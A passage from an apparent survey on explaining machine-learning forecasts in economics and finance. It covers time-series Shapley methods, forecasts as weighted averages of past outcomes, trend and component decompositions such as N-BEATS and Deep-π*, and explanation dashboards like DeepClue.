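Yesterday scores 12 and the earlier month scores 2, whichever period switches first, and removal gives the same scores. The 6-point jump no longer has to be divided between the periods because it now belongs entirely to yesterday. However, the score of 12 doesn't show which aspect of yesterday mattered. A very turbulent day with normal trading could have the same score.

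Integrated gradients scores every input on every day, so users can add up the scores by day or by variable. García-García and colleagues report that it is better than permutation importance at identifying when an important event happened, but worse at identifying which variable mattered.

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022), a method designed for medical data, divides a series into windows and calculates one Shapley value for each. On series of 120 hourly measurements, merging every 10 neighbouring hours cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. A dynamic version uses narrow windows where the Shapley values are large and wide ones elsewhere. García-García and colleagues suggest using WindowSHAP for forecasts of government default, to find out whether a model is responding to a year of gradual deterioration or to a shock in the last week.

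The width of a window affects what a reader concludes. Suppose the earlier month in the example has 21 trading days, each with volatility of 20, so each day contributes about 0.1 of the month's 2 points. If the windows were weeks, yesterday and the four days before it would share a score of 12.4, and a reader might think the whole week had been turbulent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which compares eight ways to divide a series, notes that methods of this kind usually assign the same score to every point in a segment. A chart of daily scores would then show all five days as moderately important, even though only one was turbulent.

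*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) scores how much each event in a sequence contributes to a model's prediction. The paper applies the method to a GRU that detects bank account takeovers. A GRU is a recurrent network, a type also used to forecast prices. Ordinary KernelSHAP changes only the latest input to a recurrent network and leaves the internal state alone, so it attributes the prediction entirely to that input. TimeSHAP replaces all the data for selected events with training averages and runs the whole sequence again.

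The median account had about 139 events, far too many to compute exact Shapley values. TimeSHAP therefore works back from the latest event until the combined effect of all older events falls below a chosen tolerance, then treats those older events as one. With Bento and colleagues' tolerance, the median sequence shrank to 14 items. Merging can hide important events whose effects cancel out. If one old event raises the model's score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, their combined effect is zero, so the method merges them.

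On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the network's fraud score and earlier events for 59%, but the split varied widely between accounts. In one case with a score of 0.84, the transaction under review contributed only 0.001. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, because it began a sequence that fraud analysts recognise of new settings, then a login, then a transfer. However, even after grouping, the contributions varied between ten repeated runs by almost as much as their average size.

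Like other importance scores, a time profile describes one trained network, and the same network trained by a different method may rely on different lags.

### Forecasts as weighted averages of past outcomes

Economists often explain a forecast by comparing the present with the past, for example by arguing that conditions resemble 1979 or 2008. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, show how to rewrite the forecasts of many models in this form:

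$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\,y_i$$

Here *yᵢ* is the actual outcome for past quarter *i*, such as the inflation that followed, and *wᵢ* is that quarter's weight in the forecast. A large positive weight means that the model treats the quarter as similar to the present, while a negative weight means that it treats the quarter as the opposite.

A small made-up model shows where the weights come from. It forecasts inflation from oil price growth, using ridge regression, and has learned from only three episodes. Both series are differences from their averages, with oil price growth in tens of percentage points and inflation in percentage points. Oil price growth today is 2. With one input, the weight on each episode is

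$$w_i = \frac{x\,x_i}{\sum_s x_s^2 + \lambda}$$

where *x* is today's input, *xᵢ* is the input in episode *i* and λ is the penalty that keeps the coefficient small. If λ is 6, the denominator is 4 + 1 + 9 + 6 = 20.

| Episode | Oil price growth | Inflation that followed | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mild rise | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slump | −3 | −6 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
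| Forecast | | | | 2.9 |

The usual explanation of this forecast multiplies a coefficient of 1.45 by today's input of 2, which also gives 2.9. Unlike the coefficient, the weights show that most of the predicted rise in inflation comes from the slump, because a linear model assumes that a rise in oil prices has an equal and opposite effect to a fall. An economist who thinks inflation responds differently to rises and falls has good reason to doubt the forecast.

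Removing the slump's contribution would leave a forecast of 1.1. Retraining the model without the slump, with the same averages and penalty, would give 2.0, because the weights on the other two episodes would increase. So although the contributions add up to the forecast, removing one does not give what the model would have predicted if that episode had never happened.

With many inputs, the weights are

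$$w = k\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where *k* lists how similar today's inputs are to those of each past quarter, *K* contains the similarities between the past quarters themselves, and *I* is the identity matrix. The second factor adjusts for past quarters that resemble one another.

This approach is most useful when a model has many inputs and little history. In slides for a talk at the European Central Bank, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026) describe a US dataset with 1,732 inputs but only 252 quarters. A list of 252 weights is much shorter than a list of 1,732 importance scores, and economists already know what happened in most of those quarters. Stock forecasters are harder to explain this way. Three years of daily data on 500 companies provide more than 300,000 training cases, so a user would have to add up the weights by month or company.

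### Precedents in a neural network

The method works for any neural network that ends in a linear layer, as most forecasters do. That layer takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use these outputs as the inputs to a ridge regression and choose the penalty that best reproduces the network's forecasts, with a match of over 99% in practice. The earlier formula for the weights on past quarters still applies, but two quarters now count as similar when they produce similar outputs in the last hidden layer, even if their inputs differ.

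This calculation holds the earlier layers fixed, although the network also learned those layers from past outcomes. A network could have learned to respond to oil prices from 1970s data, yet that decade could still receive a small weight in a particular forecast. The weights therefore show which outcomes the last layer combines, but not how each episode shaped the rest of the network. The weights are also estimates, and the 2026 slides list confidence bands for them as future work.

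Goulet Coulombe and colleagues treat the weights as a portfolio and borrow several warning signs from finance. Concentration is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that goes to the top 5% of quarters. The short position is the sum of the negative weights. Leverage is the sum of all the weights, and a value well above 1 means the model is amplifying past outcomes.

### The inflation surge after the pandemic

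Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trained several models on US data from 1961 to 2019 and examined their inflation forecasts for later years. In the third quarter of 2020, inflation was 4.5%, but every model forecast less, and some forecasts were as low as −5%. One reason is that the models gave heavy weight to the 2008–2009 financial crisis, especially the last quarter of 2008, when oil prices had also fallen sharply. In the plain feed-forward network, the first quarter of 2009 alone had a weight of more than 0.2, and the weights added up to 3.18. An analyst could have seen both of these warning signs before the inflation figure came out.

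Some models also gave negative weights to the inflation of the late 1970s, which lowered their forecasts further. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that removing these doubtful contributions brought the forecasts much closer to the actual figure. As the oil example shows, removing them is only a rough correction, because retraining a model without those episodes would also change its other weights.

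*Explaining machine learning based forecasts through historical analogies*, a policy brief by the same researchers, compares how two models forecast inflation in early 2021, when it was beginning to rise. Boosted trees relied mainly on the previous 30 years, when inflation was low and stable, and predicted a return to normal. The other model was a "hemisphere" neural network, whose structure follows an economic theory that links inflation to expectations and spare capacity. It gave the most weight to the second quarter of 1979, at the start of the second oil crisis, and predicted higher inflation. By the second quarter of 2022, when inflation peaked, both models relied on the 1970s.

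Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that by mid-2021 an analyst with these weights would have had quantitative support for expecting high inflation. The same analyst would also have had support for expecting the opposite, because in the second quarter of 2021 the plain network gave the 1970s almost no weight and forecast a sharp fall in inflation. That forecast missed the actual figure by about 7.5 percentage points. The analyst could see from the weights which precedents the models disagreed about, but needed later data to tell which were better.

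Relying on the right decade did not make a model much more accurate overall. From 2021 to early 2024, the hemisphere network's typical error was 10% lower than that of a simple formula based on past inflation, and the boosted trees' was 1% lower. With 2020 included, the network's error was 36% higher than the formula's, and the trees' was 20% lower.

### Precedents for boosted trees

The May 2026 version of *LGB+* applies the same idea to a model that is not a neural network. The model alternates blocks of small decision trees with simple linear corrections. Because its forecast is the sum of a tree part and a linear part, the weight on each past period splits the same way.

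For the second quarter of 2009, the model predicted that US unemployment would rise by 0.98 percentage points, and it actually rose by 1.03. The four quarters up to early 2009 had a combined weight of 0.350, mostly from the linear part of the model, which captured the tendency of rapidly rising unemployment to keep rising. The forecast also rested on a comparison with an earlier recession. The four quarters from late 1974, after the oil embargo, had a weight of 0.241, which came from both parts of the model.

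The model's forecast of housing construction for the third quarter of 2022 drew on early 1981, when interest rates were also very high. It gave almost no weight to the housing collapse of 2007–2008, which *LGB+* considers sensible because risky lending, not expensive borrowing, caused that collapse. Quarters around 1983, when interest rates were falling and construction was recovering, the reverse of 2022, had negative weights. A neural network's weights cannot be split in this way unless the network also has separate linear and nonlinear parts.

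### When a precedent is a poor one

A model measures similarity from its inputs, so it can match two episodes that have different causes. In both 2008 and 2020, output and oil prices fell and share prices dropped sharply, but a financial crisis caused the 2008 downturn and a pandemic shutdown caused the one in 2020. The inputs contained little to distinguish the two downturns. An economist can use knowledge the model lacks to reject such a precedent, but only tests with people can show whether this leads to better decisions.

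A forecast can also be right even when it rests on poor precedents. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' feed-forward network and random forest, using data up to early 2024, predicted that US output would shrink slightly in the first quarter of 2025. Both relied on the financial crisis and the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s. Output did shrink slightly, but mainly because companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect, which had not happened in any of those recessions. The same models had also drawn on the financial crisis, along with earlier periods of rapid interest rate rises, when they wrongly predicted a contraction after the rate rises of 2022.

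## Splitting a forecast into trend and other components

A component decomposition splits a forecast into parts that add up to it. These parts can be patterns over time, such as a trend, or economic concepts, such as the effect of inflation expectations. Feature importance instead assigns credit to the inputs. One input can contribute to several components, and one component can depend on dozens of inputs. Economists often find components easier to discuss than a long list of scores because they already think in terms of trends and expectations. But a trend can't be observed directly, and different definitions of it split the same forecast differently.

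### Three ways to split the same forecast

One way to split today's forecast of 30 is to group the terms in the example forecaster's formula. The slow part is 4 + 0.4*m*, or 12. We call it slow because the previous month's average, *m*, changes little from day to day. The fast part is 0.4*d*, also 12. The remaining 6 points are the jump, which we can call a joint shock. Unlike Shapley values, this split does not have to divide the jump between *d* and *v*.

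The constant of 4 could equally be assigned to the fast part. The slow part would then be 8 and the fast part 16, which would make yesterday's turbulence seem twice as important as the slow level without changing the forecast. Comparing today with the calm baseline day avoids this problem, because the slow part has risen by 2 points, the fast part by 6 and the shock by 6 wherever the constant is assigned.

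A different definition of "fast" changes even those figures. Economists often measure short-term movements from the slow level, so that they are zero on an ordinary day. We can rewrite the formula that way:

$$\text{forecast} = (4 + 0.8m) + 0.4(d - m) + \text{jump}$$

| | Constant in the slow part | Constant in the fast part | Fast part measured from *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 12 | 8 | 20 |
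| Fast part | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Joint shock | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Forecast | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rise in slow part since the calm day | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rise in fast part since the calm day | 6 | 6 | 4 |

No amount of data could show which of the three splits is right, because they all give the same forecast on every possible day. Users of a network that splits its forecast therefore need to know which restrictions on each component keep it from including what belongs in another.

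### Trend and seasonality blocks

*N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that forecasts a series from its own recent history. The network is a chain of blocks, each of which outputs a partial forecast and a reconstruction of whatever it can account for in the history. The network subtracts the reconstruction and passes the remaining history to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of the partial forecasts.

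In the interpretable version, the first three blocks can produce only a trend and the next three only a seasonal pattern:

$$\text{trend}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{p} \theta_i t^i, \qquad \text{seasonality}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor H/2 - 1\rfloor} \bigl[a_i \cos(2\pi i t) + b_i \sin(2\pi i t)\bigr]$$

Here *H* is the number of periods in the forecast, and *t* runs from 0 in the first period to just under 1 in the last. The network computes the coefficients θ, *a* and *b* for each series. The power *p* is usually 2 or 3, so the trend is a line or a gentle curve.

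A curve this simple cannot follow a pattern that repeats every few months, so the trend blocks cannot absorb much seasonality. The seasonal blocks are far more flexible. Their formula combines nearly as many independent shapes as there are dates to forecast (17 for an 18-month forecast), which is enough to draw almost any path, including a nearly straight upward line. Both formulas also include a constant (the terms with *i* = 0), so either part can hold the level of the series, as in the example. The trend stays out of the seasonal part mainly because the trend blocks come first and remove what they can before the seasonal blocks receive the history.

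The order seems to work. In the six series that Oreshkin and colleagues plot, the trend is smooth, the seasonal part is regular, and the trend is small when the series has no obvious one. When they split an unrestricted version of the network into two halves, both contained a mixture of trend and seasonality. The restrictions also barely reduced accuracy. On the 100,000 business, financial and economic series of the M4 forecasting competition, both versions had an average percentage error of 11.17%. On tourism data, the interpretable version was slightly worse, at 18.97% compared with 18.47%.

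These error figures come from the median forecast of 180 separately trained models. The median trend plus the median seasonal part does not generally equal the median forecast, so a user who wants an exact split has to use a single model or the mean across models instead of the median. The parts also describe only the shape of the forecast path, so a forecast for tomorrow alone, such as the example forecaster's, cannot be split this way.

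### Separate networks for a filtered price

Another design splits the data before passing it to any network. Arsenault and colleagues describe a 2021 stock forecaster by Xiong and colleagues that uses the Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics. The filter divides the opening, closing, high and low prices into a long-term trend and short-term fluctuations. One GRU models the trend, another models the fluctuations, and the forecaster combines their outputs. This combination was more accurate than a single GRU.

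For a series of prices *y*, the filter finds the trend *g* that minimises

$$\sum_t (y_t - g_t)^2 + \eta \sum_t (g_t - 2g_{t-1} + g_{t-2})^2$$

The first sum keeps the trend close to the price, and the second penalises bends in the trend. If η is zero, the trend is the price itself and there are no fluctuations. If η is very large, the trend is a straight line. By choosing η, the user decides how much of each price movement counts as trend.

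The filter can also leak future information into the inputs. Suppose the price is 100 on the first two days and 107 on the third, and η is 1. With only the first two days of data, there is no bend to penalise, so the trend is 100 on both days. With all three days, the trend becomes 99, 102 and 106. The second day's price is now 2 below its trend, only because the price rose on the third day. A network given this figure as an input for the second day would have a hint about the next day's rise.

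Researchers leak future prices into the trend whenever they filter a whole series before dividing it into training and test periods. Arsenault and colleagues do not say which prices the filter used on each date, so it is hard to judge how much of the paired GRUs' advantage was real. The safe method is to run the filter again each day on past prices alone. But the latest trend value, which matters most for the forecast, may then change considerably when later prices arrive.

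A forecaster can also contain a readable part that is not a component of its forecast. In a 2022 model by Panja and colleagues, a conventional linear model called ARIMA first fits the series. A small neural network then takes ARIMA's errors and the original series and produces the forecast. Arsenault and colleagues count the model as interpretable because ARIMA is, though they concede that it is not the most interpretable model. Since the network produces the whole forecast, ARIMA's part may not remain unchanged in it. Adding the network's output to ARIMA's instead would give a true decomposition.

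### Branches for slack and expectations

The hemisphere network that relied on 1979 when forecasting inflation in early 2021 is also a decomposition. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, explains its design. The theory behind it is the Phillips curve, which links inflation to expected inflation and to slack, meaning how far the economy is running below its capacity. Economists cannot observe either one directly. The network estimates both from a database of 248 quarterly US series, using four separate branches whose outputs it adds up:

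| Branch | Inputs besides the date |
|---|---|
| Long-run expectations | None |
| Short-run expectations | Surveys of expected inflation, past inflation, price indexes |
| Slack | Employment, industrial production, national accounts |
| Commodity prices | Oil, gas and metals prices |

Each branch's output is in percentage points of inflation. The inputs a branch receives limit what it can respond to. The long-run branch receives only the date, so it cannot respond to any event in the data. The slack branch does not receive oil prices, but industrial production often moves with them, so the branch can still capture some of their effect.

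Because the model sums the outputs of its branches, it also cannot capture interactions between them, such as expectations mattering more when workers are scarce. Goulet Coulombe proposes testing this restriction by training an ordinary network on the same data and comparing accuracy. If the branched network is as accurate, the restriction has done little harm to its forecasts, but that would not show that the slack branch measures slack.

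The components also depend on other modelling choices. A branch with 40 times as many inputs as another would start training with much more influence, so one version of the network scales down the inputs of the larger branches. The data also don't determine how the average level of inflation divides between long-run and short-run expectations. Goulet Coulombe assigns this average to the long-run branch by giving the other three branches an average of zero. This is the same kind of choice as where to put the constant in the example.

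The slack branch also combines the amount of slack, or gap, with inflation's sensitivity to it. A contribution of 2 points could come from a gap of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.5, or from a gap of 2 and a sensitivity of 1. One version of the network separates the gap from the sensitivity by assuming that the sensitivity depends only on the date and is never negative. It then scales the gap to vary as much as the US Congressional Budget Office's estimate does.

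The branches help show why a forecast went wrong. The network's forecasts for late 2020 were far too low, and the whole error came from the slack branch, which responded to the lockdowns as if they were an ordinary recession. The network, trained only on data up to 2019, attributed the rise in inflation in 2021 to both short-run expectations and a tight economy. To see what the slack branch relied on, Goulet Coulombe shuffled each variable and measured how much the branch's output changed. Weekly hours in manufacturing and an index of job advertisements mattered most, while GDP and the unemployment rate, the usual measures of slack, hardly mattered.

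The estimated gap depends on which inflation rate the network forecasts. When the target was next quarter's consumer price inflation, the gap pointed to a slack economy in the second quarter of 2021. When the target was core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) or average inflation over the next year, it pointed to a very tight economy from the end of 2020. The three gaps followed a similar pattern over earlier decades, which suggests that they reflect something real in common. But the amount of slack in an economy on a given date cannot depend on which inflation rate a researcher forecasts. The branch's output is the combination of activity data that best predicts one target, so calling it slack is an interpretation.

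### A trend that depends only on indicators

In the usual models of trend inflation, random shocks move the trend, so the model cannot give a reason when the trend rises. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-$\pi^*$*, replaces the shocks with a neural network. Montes-Galdón works at the European Central Bank, but the model is of US inflation. It has two equations:

$$\pi_t = \sum_{p=1}^{12} \phi_p \pi_{t-p} + \Bigl(1 - \sum_{p=1}^{12} \phi_p\Bigr)\pi^*_t + \text{error}_t$$

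$$\pi^*_t = \theta\,\pi^*_{t-1} + (1-\theta)\,\tau_t$$

Here π is monthly inflation, π\* is its trend, and τ is the output of a neural network that takes 122 monthly indicators. In the first equation, inflation depends on its last 12 values and returns to the trend after a disturbance. In the second, the trend moves a small part of the way towards τ each month. The trend has no shock of its own, so every movement in it comes from the indicators.

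Montes-Galdón sets θ to 0.995 instead of estimating it, and this choice separates the trend from the rest of inflation. The trend covers only 0.5% of its distance to τ each month, but the network can move it faster by using extreme values of τ. To raise the trend by 0.25 points in one month, τ must be about 50 percentage points above it. τ is therefore better understood as a push on the trend than as an inflation rate that economic conditions imply. A limit on τ caps the trend's monthly movement at about 0.8 points, but that still allows nearly 10 points a year, so the trend's smoothness also depends on the settings that discourage the network from fitting individual months.

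Montes-Galdón trains the model either to fit current inflation, which gives a "current trend", or to forecast inflation accurately over the next 12 months, which gives a "forward-looking trend". Each method is used with two network designs, an encoder and an attention design. The encoder uses only the current month's indicators, which it compresses layer by layer into one number. The attention design first averages each indicator over the current and past months, with more weight on recent months and on months with similar conditions. Each combination is run once with constant volatility and once with changing volatility, which gives eight estimates, each the average of five networks.

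To explain the trend, Montes-Galdón sorts the indicators into nine groups: real activity, employment, housing, orders and inventories, money and credit, the stock market, interest and exchange rates, prices, and others. Nine groups have only 512 subsets, which is few enough to calculate exact Shapley values for τ, with missing groups set to their medians. The trend is a weighted sum of past values of τ, so a group's contribution to the trend is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values. A group that pushes τ in one direction for many months builds up a large contribution, which then fades slowly.

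### The rise in trend inflation after the pandemic

The data run from February 1970 to December 2025. All the trends rose by about 5 or 6 percentage points between January 2019 and their post-pandemic peaks. The table divides the rise among the groups for the versions with changing volatility, combining the three smallest groups under "other":

| | Current trend, encoder | Current trend, attention | Forward-looking trend, encoder | Forward-looking trend, attention |
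|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.45 | 0.83 | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 2.08 | 2.76 | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Housing | 0.23 | −0.69 | −0.37 | −0.41 |
| Money and credit | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Prices | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.49 | −0.30 | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| Total | 5.12 | 5.34 | 4.91 | 5.56 |

The columns do not add up exactly to the totals, because the trend would have moved slightly even with every indicator at its median.

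Employment contributed most to the current trend in both designs, accounting for 41% to 52% of the rise across the four estimates. The finding is more credible because the two designs agree, and it is consistent with the record number of job vacancies at the time.

The encoder attributes most of the rise in the forward-looking trend to real activity and employment, while the attention design attributes half of it to money and credit. The results differ because the designs use past data differently. Money and credit surged within a few months in spring 2020. The encoder could respond only in those months, but the attention design's averages kept the surge among its inputs for longer. When Montes-Galdón removed the past months of the money and credit indicators from the averages, the group's contribution fell from 2.78 to 1.31 points. Averaging reduced real activity's contribution, because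 the collapse of April 2020 and the rebound after it partly cancelled out.

Money and credit contributed between 0.41 and 1.34 points in the five encoder networks and between 2.55 and 2.96 in the five attention networks, so random differences in training do not explain the disagreement. Accuracy gives only a slight reason to prefer the encoder's explanation. From 2021 to 2023, the typical errors of the two designs' forecasts differed by only 1% to 2%. With constant volatility, however, the encoder's error over the next 12 months was about 5% lower, a statistically significant difference. Montes-Galdón treats the choice between the two explanations as uncertain.

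Montes-Galdón replaced the encoder with a single linear layer, and the forecasts from its forward-looking trend were about as accurate as those of the encoder with constant volatility. But the linear version explained the rise differently, attributing 4.42 points to employment and −3.68 to housing, compared with 1.84 and −0.41 in the encoder. Its trend was also about twice as volatile from month to month as the encoder's.

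### Comparison with professional forecasters

Montes-Galdón also retrained the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023 on the data up to that month, and compared its forecasts with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. In the first survey of 2021, the professionals expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year. The model with the forward-looking trend forecast 3.8% with the encoder and 3.9% with the attention design, and inflation turned out to be 7.3%. Both forecasts were closer than the professionals', but they closed only about a third of the gap to the outcome. By the third quarter, the model was much closer, forecasting 7.5% with the encoder and 6.8% with the attention design, while the professionals expected 2.8% and the outcome was 8.1%.

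When inflation fell, from the third quarter of 2022, the professionals' typical error was 0.5 points and the model's was 2.1 to 2.3. Over the whole period the model did better, with a typical error of 2.1 to 2.2 points against 3.1 for the professionals. But a simple formula that used only the last 12 months of inflation also had an error of 2.1. The 122 indicators therefore did not improve these forecasts on average, so the model's accuracy is weak evidence that it identified what was driving inflation.

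The comparison also favours the model in two ways. The model used figures as revised up to September 2026, while the professionals had only those published at the time. Montes-Galdón also designed it after the surge, when the outcome was already known.

### How later data changed the explanation

Trend estimates are often unreliable at the end of a sample, which is where a forecaster needs them. Orphanides and van Norden showed in 2002 that later revisions to estimates of the US output gap were about as large as the gap itself. Deep-$\pi^*$ avoids one cause of this unreliability because, once the network is trained, the trend in a given month depends only on indicators up to that month, so data from later months cannot change it. But retraining the network changes the whole history of the trend.

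The revisions were large. The real-time value of the current trend differed from the final estimate by 1.0 to 1.2 points on average, about the same as for a standard model whose trend has random shocks. The forward-looking trend differed by 2.1 to 2.3 points. In real time, the forward-looking trend peaked in June 2022, the same month as inflation, so it gave no early warning of the peak. In the final estimates it peaked in March 2021, 8 to 12 months before the current trend.

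The explanation changed even more than the trend. The table shows two accounts of how much employment had added to the forward-looking trend between January 2019 and June 2022:

| | Networks trained on data up to June 2022 | Networks trained on data up to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 5.55 | 1.66 |
| Attention | 5.03 | −0.27 |

In mid-2022, a central bank using either design would have concluded that the labour market was by far the main reason for high trend inflation. Retrained with three and a half more years of data, the attention design attributes none of the rise to the labour market. Montes-Galdón explains that the networks had learned from 2021 that rising inflation follows a tight labour market. Inflation then fell while the labour market stayed tight, so retraining reduced the weight on employment. The attributions changed because the two sets of Shapley values, though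 both exact, describe different trained networks.

### Components and causes

A component's name can suggest a cause that the model has not identified. Montes-Galdón warns that the nine groups are not structural shocks, the economists' term for independent causes such as a sudden rise in demand or a cut in oil supply. Job vacancies rise both when firms expand and when people leave the workforce, so employment's contribution could reflect either demand or supply. A central bank would want to know which, because it usually responds to strong demand but tries to ignore temporary supply problems.

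Interest rates show how misleading a causal reading can be. From January 2023 to December 2025, the contribution of interest and exchange rates rose in all four estimates with changing volatility, mostly because long-term rates fell relative to the Federal Reserve's policy rate, which it had raised to fight inflation. Anyone who took the contributions as causes would conclude that tighter monetary policy had pushed trend inflation up.

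## Visual dashboards and written explanations

Analysts usually see an explanation on a screen beside recent news and charts of past prices, increasingly with a paragraph of text that summarizes it. *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines a dashboard as a collection of interactive charts on a single screen that communicates findings from data and supports decisions.

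### What a dashboard adds

Suppose a dashboard shows today's Shapley values for the example forecaster (9 for *d*, 2 for *m* and 3 for *v*) next to a chart of past forecasts and outcomes. The user selects the last five days with both a turbulent market and heavy trading. Actual volatility was 5 to 7 points below the forecast on all five, while the errors on other days were small. The jump adds 6 points on exactly those days, so it is probably a mistake the model learned, and the user could not have found it from the Shapley values alone.

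A dashboard is an explanation in its own right only in that it lets people compare a forecast with earlier ones and check the stated reasons against the data. The reasons themselves come from the method behind each chart. If the dashboard showed integrated gradients instead of Shapley values, volume would score zero however well the chart was designed. Users could still discover that volume matters if the dashboard let them enter normal volume and rerun the model, because the forecast would drop from 30 to 24.

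### DeepClue's network for news headlines

In *DeepClue*, Shi, Teng and colleagues (2018) built a dashboard for networks that forecast a company's share price from news headlines. They collected 341,310 Reuters and Bloomberg articles from 2006 to 2015 and trained a separate network for each company. Each network takes the previous day's headlines about its company and predicts the next price change in dollars.

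The network represents each word as a vector of 50 numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning. It combines the vectors in three steps:

$$u = \tanh(v_1 + v_2), \qquad t = \sum u, \qquad s = \text{average of all } t$$

Here *v₁* and *v₂* are the vectors of two neighbouring words, *u* represents the two-word phrase, *t* the headline and *s* the whole day's news. Tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The last layers turn *s* into a forecast.

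The network combines words into phrases and phrases into headlines, so layer-wise relevance propagation can give each word, phrase and headline a score in dollars. But adding two vectors ignores their order. "Apple sues Samsung" and "Samsung sues Apple" contain the same neighbouring pairs, so the network makes the same forecast from either headline. A user who saw the scores for only one of them would have no reason to suspect this.

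### Four linked views

DeepClue's screen has four parts. A timeline shows the actual and forecast prices. Below it, bar charts on the same time axis show how much each group of keywords contributed to each day's forecast. A document list shows the headlines for a selected keyword and period, and a map places keywords close together if their scores rose and fell on similar days. The parts are linked, so a user can go from a sharp fall in the price to the keywords that lowered that day's forecast, then to phrases containing them, and finally to the articles.

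The network for Apple had 1,801 relevant keywords, too many to list, so Shi and colleagues grouped them. Neither the words' meanings nor their daily scores produced clear groups. They then added each word's scores to those of the words closest to it in meaning, which produced four heavily overlapping groups. This step makes words with many shared neighbours look alike even if their own scores are dissimilar, so the groups are partly a product of the method. They can help a user explore the keywords, but they are not necessarily themes that the network has learned.

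### What a trader and an analyst found

A trader from a private fund used DeepClue to look for signals in Apple's share price. For 19 October 2011, when the price fell by $3.16, the keywords that lowered the forecast most included "money" and "results". These led the trader to an article reporting that Apple had missed expectations for the first time in years. For 14 October, when the price rose by $1.81, the keyword "infringe" led to a report that a US judge had said Samsung's tablets infringed Apple's patents.

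Both explanations make sense, but the trader had looked for days with a large price change, a small forecast error and a large contribution from the news. Explanations are likely to look good on days chosen this way. A trader deciding before the market moves cannot know which forecasts will have small errors.

An analyst learned more by examining the network's failures. On 28 January 2014, Apple's shares fell by 7% after weak iPhone sales, but the network had forecast a drop of only $0.39. The document list included a headline saying that Apple was "down after the bell", meaning after the previous day's close. During the trading day, the price fell by $0.32, close to the forecast. The network had learned to forecast changes during trading hours, although much of the news affected prices overnight. Shi and colleagues then measured price changes from one close to the next, which improved average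 performance.

The analyst found that fault by comparing the forecast, the price history and the text of an article; the relevance scores alone would not have exposed it. The scores did reveal a different problem on the same day. A headline saying that iPhone sales lagged Wall Street's view lowered the forecast, but one saying that sales and outlook lagged targets raised it.

The analyst found another fault in the forecast for 24 April 2014. The headline "Wall Street snaps six-day run; Apple to split stock" had lowered the forecast, apparently because its first half was bad news about the overall market. Shi and colleagues found 443 Apple headlines with semicolons and removed the irrelevant parts from 319 of them. After retraining, accuracy rose by 3.7% on the training data but only 0.7% on the test data, which is about one more correct day out of 177.

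### Overfitting on tweets

Shi and colleagues also trained a network on tweets about Google. In spring 2015, trading on its forecasts lost up to 7%, while trading on the news-based forecasts gained up to 5%. An analyst used DeepClue to find out why.

On 20 April, the Twitter network forecast a rise of $15.39, and the price rose by $11.79. The words "chat" and "trade" each added $2.48 to the forecast, but most of the tweets containing "chat" advertised live chats about stocks. On two other days, the top phrase was "stock pick", which came from spam. It raised the forecast on one day and lowered it on the other. The analyst concluded that the network had overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental patterns in its training data.

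The tweets are good evidence for this conclusion. Shi and colleagues also point out that the full forecasts had the right direction on 22 of 23 days, compared with 15 for the part that came from words, and call this gap a sign of overfitting. The usual test for overfitting compares results on training data with results on new data, which these two figures do not do. The 22-day figure also fits poorly with the trading loss, since a model that accurate should normally make money. The accuracy figure and the trading result may refer to different price changes, such as those with and without overnight trading.

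Arsenault and colleagues present DeepClue as an example of explanations increasing a user's confidence in a model. But the most useful findings from DeepClue were faults, which should have lowered confidence in the affected forecasts.

### How strong the evidence for DeepClue is

The case studies show that a dashboard can help people find faults, but not how often it does. Shi and colleagues ran what they call informal pilot studies, gathering feedback from three traders at one fund and from researchers who build such models. The traders liked starting with an overview and then going into detail. They also asked for a chart of trading returns, which Shi and colleagues added. Nobody compared the decisions traders made using DeepClue with those they made without it or with a plain list of headlines.

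In the only controlled experiment with people, 24 graduate students in international finance forecast the direction of Apple's share price from headlines and were right 51.1% of the time. The network was right 55.9% of the time, but this was an average over nine companies. The students did not use the dashboard, so the experiment did not measure its value.

Arsenault and colleagues describe a 2020 network that forecasts Thailand's share index from text and numbers and uses integrated gradients to find the words that raised or lowered each forecast. In *IKNet*, Kim and Park (2025) calculate Shapley values for the news keywords behind S&P 500 forecasts. On data from 2015 to 2024, their network's typical error was up to 32.9% lower than that of the recurrent networks and transformers they compared it with. Greater accuracy does not make the keyword scores more meaningful, and a user would still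 need to open the articles to rule out the kind of spam that the Google analyst found.

### Displays for model developers

*DeepVix* (Dang, Van and colleagues, 2020) describes a dashboard that shows an LSTM's internal weights rather than the reasons for a forecast. It draws the network as units connected by lines, with thicker lines for larger weights, and shows how the weights change during training. According to Arsenault and colleagues, the dashboard also shows the network's design, training settings, and errors on training and test data.

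iDataVisualizationLab, which calls the tool DeepViz, gives an example in which an LSTM forecasts Friday's S&P 500 close from the prices and volumes of the previous four days. After three passes through the training data, three of the four units in the last hidden layer output zero for many cases. After ten passes, the units' outputs followed the actual prices much more closely. A developer could use this view to decide whether to train for longer or make the network smaller.

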